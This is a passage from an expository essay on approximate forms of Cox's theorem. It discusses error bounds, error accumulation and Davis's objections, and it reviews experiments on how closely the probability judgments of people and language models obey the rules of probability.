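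Their proof first subtracts the closest additive function. Some sets then have the largest remaining error, M. It then cuts many of these sets into pieces and reassembles the pieces into fewer sets. Each cut or join changes the total error by at most Δ, and no new set can have an error above M. The fewer sets must therefore have nearly the same total error, which is possible only if M is a modest multiple of Δ. Expander graphs, which are sparse but very well connected networks, ensure that the pieces in each new set don't overlap.

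The constant can't fall below 3. *Approximate modularity* (Gnacik, Guzik and Kania, 2020) shows this with a function defined on sets of cases, where the cases are split into equal blocks. The function is 0 for the empty set, 3 for any set that contains one whole block and at least one case from every other block, and 1 for all remaining sets. It obeys the sum rule within 1, but its distance from the nearest additive function approaches 3 as the blocks grow larger and more numerous. The paper also reports a smaller constant, below 12.62, from *Approximate Modularity Revisited* (2016). This constant applies when the general rule for "or", which allows for overlap, holds within the stated error for every pair of sets.

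For the reasoner, Δ is 3ε, so some additive function is within about 56ε of her beliefs given X. This function may assign small negative weights, and its total may not be exactly 1. Setting the negative weights to 0 and rescaling the rest fixes both problems but roughly doubles the error. So for any fixed X, her beliefs are within 114ε of a probability distribution, however many cases there are.

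The bound is useful for double-precision arithmetic, where errors of about 10^-16 give a distance from a probability of about 10^-14, but not for a person who rounds to whole percentages. Suppose a forecaster rounds exact probabilities this way. She might round 0.9051 to 0.91, 0.9551 to 0.96, and their product of about 0.864 to 0.86. Since 0.91 × 0.96 is about 0.874, her error in the product rule is above 0.01. The bound then exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, even though her beliefs are all within 0.005 of a probability.

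Another weakness is that the argument gives a separate distribution for each X, while the original question asked for one that covers every X. Under the distribution for her starting information, her belief in A supposing B is within about 228ε/Pr(B) of Pr(A|B). With ε at one in a million, the bound is about 0.002 when B has a probability of 0.1. When B has a probability of one in 10,000, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

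The near-product rule can be derived from weaker premises. Dupré and Tipler derived the exact rule from estimates of quantities, and their short proof can be adapted to premises that hold only approximately. Let r be the reasoner's belief in A supposing B. Supposing B, then, she has the same estimate for A as for the constant r. If their version of Cox's axiom holds within ε, her belief in "A and B" is within ε of her estimate of the quantity that is r when B is true and 0 otherwise. If rescaling also holds within ε, that estimate is within ε of r × Bel(B|X). The product rule therefore holds within 2ε. This approximate theorem still assumes, as the original does, that the scale is fixed in advance. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Quantum Probability* (2021) pursues a related idea in quantum theory, using fuzzy versions of "and" and "or" that satisfy the required symmetries only approximately.

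### How errors build up

The constants above are for comparing a reasoner's finished beliefs with a probability. A system that calculates its beliefs step by step has another problem, because each step starts with the errors from the previous step.

Suppose each conjunction introduces a relative error of at most η, so the system's result is between 1 − η and 1 + η times the correct product. After n conjunctions, the result may be too high by a factor of up to (1 + η)^n, which is a relative error of about nη while nη is small. With an error of 1% per step, the result can be about 10.5% too high after ten steps, 2.7 times the correct value after a hundred, and about 21,000 times the correct value after a thousand. In double precision, a million steps still give a relative error of only about 10^-10.

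These are worst cases. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, they partly cancel, and the typical total grows like the square root of n.

A large relative error in a small belief changes it little in absolute terms, but can matter a lot when the system compares it with another small belief. The probability that 100 independent claims are all true, when each has a probability of 0.9, is about 0.000027, and multiplying it by 2.7 still leaves it below 0.0001. But suppose the system weighs two explanations against 100 pieces of evidence, and at each step makes a 1% error in favour of one explanation and a 1% error against the other. If the evidence is balanced, the system can end up with odds of 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.5. For a long chain of n steps to give nearly probabilistic beliefs, the error per step must therefore be small compared with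 1/n.

### A probabilistic model need not be a useful one

One objection to the exact theorem would apply even to a perfect approximate version. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the computer scientist Davis (2013) grants the assumptions but concludes that very little follows for somebody building a reasoning system, because the theorems show only that some probabilistic model exists, not that it is sensible or small enough to use.

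Size is a problem because a probability distribution over k propositions can require 2^k − 1 independent numbers. *Probable Probabilities* gives the example of 300 simple propositions, which have about 10^90 independent probabilities, and says that 300 is far too few for many real problems. Practical models avoid this by assuming that most propositions are independent of most others, but Cox's theorem doesn't imply that a reasoner's beliefs have this structure.

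Davis gives the example of a job interview that includes a ten-question exam. Of the applicants who answer at least five correctly, 90% get an offer, and 90% of the rest are rejected. Alice writes a program that predicts an offer whenever the score is five or more, and it is right 90% of the time. Bob builds a probabilistic network in which the decision depends on all ten answers. He has to learn 1,024 numbers, and needs about a million past cases to do so accurately. Doug takes Alice's rule and adds that it is correct with probability 0.9. His model is probabilistic and small, but Davis thinks it adds essentially nothing to hers.

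The other half of the objection is that a model can obey every rule and still be absurd. Suppose people who don't know that all Roman Catholic priests are men are shown photographs of priests, all male. After each photograph, they estimate the probability that all 400,000 priests are male. One model starts with a probability of 0.1 for "all male" and 0.1 for "all female", and spreads the rest evenly over the proportions in between. After eleven photographs, the probability of "all male" has risen to 0.6. Another model treats each priest's sex as a separate coin toss, so seeing eleven male priests reveals nothing about the others, and the probability of "all male" remains extremely small. The second model is absurd for priests but about right for the sexes of babies born in Brazil last year. Cox's theorem allows either model in either case. Davis argues that someone who swapped the models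 would be more irrational, in the ordinary sense, than someone who occasionally judged a conjunction likelier than one of its parts.

Davis imagines a subject whose belief that all priests are male goes from 0.1 to 0.9 after one photograph, stays there after two, and drops back to 0.1 after three. Probability theory allows this if the subject has suitable beliefs about how many photographs the experimenter would show if the claim were true or false. A guarantee that a system's beliefs are within δ of some probability distribution would therefore not show that they are within δ of a reasonable one.

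The best reply uses Davis's own concessions. He accepts that applying the rules of probability to a well-grounded probabilistic model, when one is available, will generally work better than combining its numbers some other way. If another calculation does better, the model presumably has a fault that one can look for. Cox's theorem supports this use of probability, as a standard for combining numbers one already has. It doesn't supply the numbers, just as deductive logic doesn't supply true premises.

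On this view, Doug's model does add something to Alice's. Suppose an applicant with a passing score also has a glowing reference. Among applicants who pass, such references are three times as common for those who get offers as for those who don't. Doug's odds of an offer rise from 9:1 to 27:1, a probability of about 0.96. Alice's program has no number to update, so she would have to write a new rule.

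This reply doesn't answer the objection about size. A system that can't store or compute the full distribution has to approximate it, and its beliefs will break the rules somewhere. Whether the violations stay small depends on the size of the approximation errors and the length of the calculation, and Cox's theorem doesn't limit either.

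## What measurements of people and language models show

Psychologists and AI researchers have measured how closely the judgments of people and language models follow the rules of probability. Cox's theorem allows any scale for belief, so some of these tests bear on it more directly than others. If the numbers given to a claim and its denial don't add up to 1, an unusual scale like the geologist's can explain it, but no change of scale can explain giving "A and B" a higher number than A.

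| Requirement | Cox assumption it bears on | Could a change of scale explain a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same question twice gives the same number | One number per belief | No |
| Equivalent claims get the same number | Classical logic | No |
| "A and B" gets no more than A | Conjunction function | No |
| A claim and its denial add up to 1 | Negation function | Yes |
| A and B together get as much as "A and B" and "A or B" together | Both functions | Yes |

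### Conjunctions and noise in people

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination. In some versions of their study, more than 80% of people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Later experimenters who used bets or clearer wording usually found rates between 10% and 50%.

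The fallacy also occurs with everyday events. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, analysed answers from 83 people about the chance that a random day in Ireland would be, for example, cloudy, cold, "cloudy and cold" or "cloudy or cold". People rated the conjunction as more likely than one of its parts in 49% of cases, and in 46% of cases in a second experiment with 66 people.

Costello and Watts attribute these errors to noise. In their model, people estimate a probability by counting the remembered days on which something happened, and they misread each memory with a small probability d. If the error-free estimate is P, the average estimate is

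P + d − 2dP

Suppose that d is 0.1, and that 20% of the remembered days were frosty and 18% were both cold and frosty. The estimates then average 0.26 for "frosty" and 0.244 for "cold and frosty", which is the right order. But individual estimates vary, and with 100 remembered days and independent errors, "cold and frosty" gets the higher estimate about three times in ten.

The bias should cancel in some combinations of answers. Costello and Watts added each person's estimates for A and B, then subtracted the estimates for "A and B" and "A or B". Probability theory requires the result to be 0, and the model also predicts an average of 0, because d raises the added and subtracted terms equally. In the first experiment the average was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 100, although individual results had a standard deviation of 27.

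The second experiment fit the model less closely. The same combination averaged −3.90, and another that should also average 0 averaged 3.82. These deviations are small, but each average comes from 594 values and is more than three standard errors from 0 if we treat the values as independent. Costello and Watts pooled the two and reported an average of −0.01, but pooling lets opposite errors cancel.

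Other combinations leave one or two d's uncancelled, so Costello and Watts used them to estimate each person's noise. People with higher noise estimates committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of this correlation results from how noise was estimated. Several of the combinations add a person's probability estimate for "A and B" and subtract the one for A, so anyone who overrates conjunctions, for whatever reason, will seem noisy.

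If the noise model is right, people's average answers are much closer to meeting Cox's conditions than their single answers are, because the average estimate is a straight-line rescaling of P. With d at 0.1, three equally likely cases that cover every possibility get average estimates of about 0.367 each, which add up to 1.1. Subtracting 0.1 from each estimate and dividing by 0.8 restores 1/3. So this total above 1 doesn't violate Cox's theorem, just as the geologist's total below 1 didn't.

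The single answers do violate the assumptions, because the same person can give the same claim different numbers on different occasions, and no function F or S can describe answers that change when nothing else does. Whether people's beliefs are probabilistic therefore depends partly on whether a single answer or the average of many counts as a belief, which the experiments don't settle. They also don't test F directly, because Costello and Watts didn't ask people how likely one event was given another.

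### Rounding and discrete confidence

Coarse levels of belief also produce apparent violations, but of a different kind. People in the weather experiments rounded about 55% of their answers to multiples of 5. Rounding can turn 12 and 11 into the same number, but it can't reverse their order, so it can't make "A and B" look more probable than A. It can shift the sum of four estimates, but only by up to 10 points if every answer is off by at most 2.5. The standard deviation of 27 is too large for rounding to explain. Repeating a question also distinguishes rounding from noise, because only noise changes the answer when the belief is fixed.

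Simple noise doesn't explain everything either. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) examined answers from 553 people in a larger study by Huang and colleagues. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, each person gave 78 probabilities for Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning various states. People rated the conjunction as more probable than at least one of its parts in 58.5% of the conjunction judgments, and as more probable than both parts in over a third of these errors.

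The probabilities given for Biden and Trump winning the same state had a sum that was off from 1 by 0.25 on average. Noise could explain that, because it can push individual sums away from 1 even if they average exactly 1. A pair of states has four possible combinations of winners, and the sum of their probabilities was off from 1 by 1.25 on average. In the noise model, this sum averages 1 + 2d, where d is the fraction of memories people misread. That is only 2 even if people misread half their memories, so an average error of 1.25 requires very large scatter or some other cause.

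The simple model also predicts that repeated answers vary equally for all events, whereas people's answers vary most for events of middling probability. A rival account, the Bayesian sampler, assumes that people draw a small sample of remembered or imagined cases and combine it with a prior expectation. Estimates from small samples vary most when the event's probability is near 1/2. Huang and colleagues got better predictions from a quantum model, in which judging one event changes the state of mind used to judge the next. In such a model, belief in "A and B" can differ from belief in "B and A", which conflicts with Cox's requirement that equivalent propositions get equal belief.

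None of these experiments shows how finely people grade their confidence, because a person with a finely graded belief may still report a round number. In *Confidence Levels During Perceptual Decision-Making Are Discrete*, Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo (2016) inferred confidence from choices instead. Nine people first judged whether a signal was above or below a reference value. The next signal was above the reference if they were right and below it if they were wrong. They knew this rule, so the more confident they were in their first answer, the more readily they should have answered "above" the second time.

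An ideal Bayesian observer would adjust the second decision smoothly as confidence in the first one rose. A model with two or three levels of confidence predicted the nine people's behaviour better than the Bayesian one. This result bears on Cox's assumption that belief values are nearly continuous, and it can't come from people rounding their reports, because nobody reported a number. But the people may have graded their confidence finely and then used a few simple rules for the second choice. The experiment also tested only one perceptual task, and a person could use three levels of confidence there and many more when thinking about elections.

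### The numbers that language models state

A language model has at least three quantities that could count as its degree of belief: the number it states, the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and what researchers can decode from its internal activity. Most tests use stated numbers. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that earlier models broke the rules of probability in ways similar to people. When the models were asked the same question repeatedly, their answers also varied most for events of moderate probability, as people's do.

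Newer models can do much better. Imannezhad and colleagues put the 78 election questions to GPT-5, released in August 2025, once for each of the 553 people. The probabilities it gave the two candidates in a state added up to 1 with an average error of only 0.00004. It still committed the conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of cases, rating a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, but it almost never rated a conjunction as more probable than both.

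GPT-5 could have produced the near-perfect sums without coherent beliefs, because its context included its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when it gave Biden's chance of winning Ohio, the context included any number it had already given for Trump.

GPT-5 gave "A or B" a lower probability than one of its parts in 18.7% of cases, almost exactly its error rate for conjunctions, and across the 553 runs the two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.97. Imannezhad and colleagues link this to an early quantum model. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 applied the rule for "not" (S) consistently but got the rule for "and" (F) wrong. "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is the denial of "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". If the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, then rating "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri" above "Biden wins Ohio" means rating "Trump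 wins Ohio or Missouri" below "Trump wins Ohio". All the conjunctions and disjunctions in the study pair up this way, so the two error rates should match.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the past 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of four ranges, or in some combination of them. They asked each question in a separate session so that the models could not see their earlier answers. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined.

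Incoherence was measured by the largest sure profit per unit staked that someone could make by betting against the model's numbers. This profit equals the distance from the numbers to the nearest probability distribution, where distance means the largest difference in any one number. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So the best model's numbers nearly matched a probability distribution on these questions, while the worst model had at least one number off by about 0.2 in a typical case.

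In GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of answers were identical in all five repetitions, so noise was not the main cause of its incoherence. Nearly all the incoherence disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions at once instead of one at a time, so it could evidently make the numbers fit together when it saw the related questions. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the request significantly raised the incoherence, which violates the requirement in Van Horn's 2017 theorem that irrelevant information leave beliefs unchanged.

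This measure is both too strict and too lenient as a test of Cox's conditions. The geologist's reports of 0.64 for "porous" and 0.04 for "not porous" are consistent but would score 0.16, worse than most of the models. The reasoner in Halpern's prize draw would score exactly 0 for any fixed information, because her violations appear only when one compares her beliefs under different suppositions.

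### Beliefs on a supposition

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did compare beliefs under different suppositions. In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each has been right before. The correct probability that one of these sources is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

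0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers separately, then compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts. A model can pass this test with wrong numbers if they are consistent with each other. On some problems he also asked the same questions in three wordings, to see which inconsistencies persisted. The table gives the gap between the direct and calculated answers as a difference in the logarithm of the odds. Near a probability of 1/2, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

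| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The first column averages over all the problems, while the second covers only the reworded problems and gives more weight to large gaps, so each column is best used to compare models. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but most of GLM's comes from answers that change with the wording. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's gap but leave most of Gemini's. The gaps that remain differ in size and direction from problem to problem, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't remove them.

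These failures probably don't come from an unusual scale. When the problems about sources and machine faults stated every probability, all seven models were almost exactly consistent, which suggests they use the ordinary scale. They did worse when the problem used words such as "usually", or when the claim was a conjunction of several linked claims. Longer reasoning didn't help. For each model, answers with large gaps tended to be further from the correct probability.

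Even perfect results on such tests wouldn't show that a model's beliefs form one probability distribution. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about tests that check claims two at a time. Suppose a model gives each of A, B and C a probability of 1/2 and is certain that every two of them have different truth values. Its beliefs about any two claims are coherent, but at least two of the three claims must have the same truth value.

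Coherent numbers can also be useless, as Davis's examples showed. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) attributes some of the apparent gain in coherence as models get larger to their becoming "more confidently degenerate". In the same paper, replacing a model's numbers with the nearest coherent ones raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on pairs consisting of a claim and its denial. It lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on pairs of paraphrases, where forcing the two answers to agree can make the better one worse.

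### How many values models use

Language models that can report their confidence as any whole number from 0 to 100 use few of those numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in answers to questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were correct. The models tended to use round numbers, even on unusual scales such as 0 to 73.

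If these reports are a model's beliefs, the model has too few levels of belief to keep lowering its belief as a conjunction grows longer, as a strictly increasing F requires. But the model may also compute a finer-grained quantity. When it writes "95", it gives a probability to every digit it could have written in each place. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) averages over those digits. On four sets of questions, Qwen3-32B stated at most 12 different values, but the averages took between 630 and 2,227.

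The finer numbers worked somewhat better for identifying which answers to reject, so they contain information that the stated numbers lack. But they aren't necessarily the model's real degrees of belief. An average over digits may partly reflect how common certain numbers are in text, and Merdjanovska and colleagues didn't test whether the averages obey the rules for "and" and "not".

### Next-word probabilities

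A language model's next-word probabilities can conflict with the numbers it states, even for the same question. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 problems in which exactly one of three labels applies, such as whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They asked Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions, one pair for each label in each problem, about whether the label was correct and whether it was not correct. They measured the model's belief both from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word and from the numbers it stated.

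When measured by next-word probabilities, the model's probabilities for a claim and its denial had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. Most sums were below 1, and in 196 pairs the model favoured "no" for both questions. When the model stated its probabilities as numbers, the average difference was 0.122, and the sums were slightly above 1 on average. The same model can therefore seem too reluctant or too ready to say yes, depending on which measure is treated as its belief.

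A sum other than 1 could reflect an unusual scale, but Li and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the scale. Exactly one of the labels X, Y and Z applies, so "not X" is equivalent to "Y or Z". Qwen's next-word probabilities for the two versions differed by 0.106 on average. The difference was 0.060 for Jev, a commercial model designed to return probabilities instead of text. Both models therefore violate Cox's assumption about classical logic.

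For claims about text, by contrast, a language model's next-word probabilities obey the rules of probability by construction. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, and the probability of a two-word sequence is the probability of the first word times the probability of the second given the first. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over texts. But "the next word is yes" is a different proposition from "the label is X", and this construction does not guarantee that the model's answers to two different questions are consistent.

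### Beliefs decoded from internal activity

A network's internal activity may contain consistent probabilities even if its answers don't. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a search for such probabilities in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained transformers on sequences from an artificial source with hidden states that influence which symbol comes next. An ideal observer who knows how the source works but can't see its state can use Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each possible state after every symbol.

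With three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the points the observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers recorded the transformer's internal activity at every position in its input and looked for a linear map from that activity to the ideal observer's probabilities. The points this map produced closely matched the predicted fractal, and the match improved as the transformer got better at predicting the next symbol.

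This is good evidence that training to predict can produce an internal record of Bayesian beliefs. It is weaker evidence that networks satisfy Cox's assumptions, because the researchers fitted the decoder to match probabilities. When a linear map with a constant term is fitted by ordinary least squares to probabilities that add up to 1, its outputs also add up to 1, whatever the network has learned. The evidence is that the decoded points lie in the right places and move as Bayes' theorem requires when new symbols arrive.

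Other decoders build in a rule more explicitly. Li and colleagues mention a method that trains a decoder to give a claim and its denial numbers that add up to about 1. Because the decoder is trained to do this, its success isn't independent evidence that the network follows the rule for "not".

The artificial source also makes the problem unusually easy to define, because its designers know every hidden state and the correct probability of each. Nobody has the same information for the claims about elections, stocks and textile plants on which language models contradict themselves. To test whether a model has coherent internal beliefs about those claims, researchers would have to fit a decoder on some of them without imposing the rules of probability, then check whether its results for the others follow those rules.
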